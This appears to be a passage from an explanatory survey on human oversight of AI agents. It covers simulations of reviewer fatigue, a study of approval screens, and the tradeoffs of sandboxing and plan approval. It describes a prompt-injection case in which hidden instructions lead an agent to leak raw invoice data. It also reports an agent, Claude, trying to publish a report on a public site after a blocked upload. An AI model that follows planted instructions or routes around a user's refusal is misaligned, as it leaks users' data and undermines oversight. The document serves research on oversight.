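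If attention runs out, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer whose chance of catching a dangerous action on review number ℓ is

$$r(\ell)=\max\big(0.2,\;1-0.02\max(0,\,\ell-C)\big)$$

The model assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews and then gets worse. If C is 25, the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th review. Turan applied this model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge.

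| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so the simulation can't show that real reviewers behave this way. Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that attention declines, but it contradicts the assumption that reviewers start out perfect, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

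### Better requests for approval

Showing people more information may help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies a leak much like the certificate example. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks permission to send. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine.

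Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The most detailed screen showed the same facts as the full log but put the combined consequence in one statement, for example, that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
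| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further, as the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either of the last two screens. Real reviewers would probably do worse, since they see hundreds of requests, few of them dangerous, and may not spend half a minute on each.

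The other way to save attention is to ask less often. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%. An agent can also ask a person to approve a whole plan at once. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, though a plan may also contain more to disagree with. An office manager might read one list of 200 files to delete but is unlikely to read 200 separate requests. The agent would still need to ask again before deleting anything that wasn't on the list.

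A refusal also has to stop more than the refused call. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another route after a user denies permission, which is a problem if the user objected to the purpose of the action. Anthropic describes a case where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.
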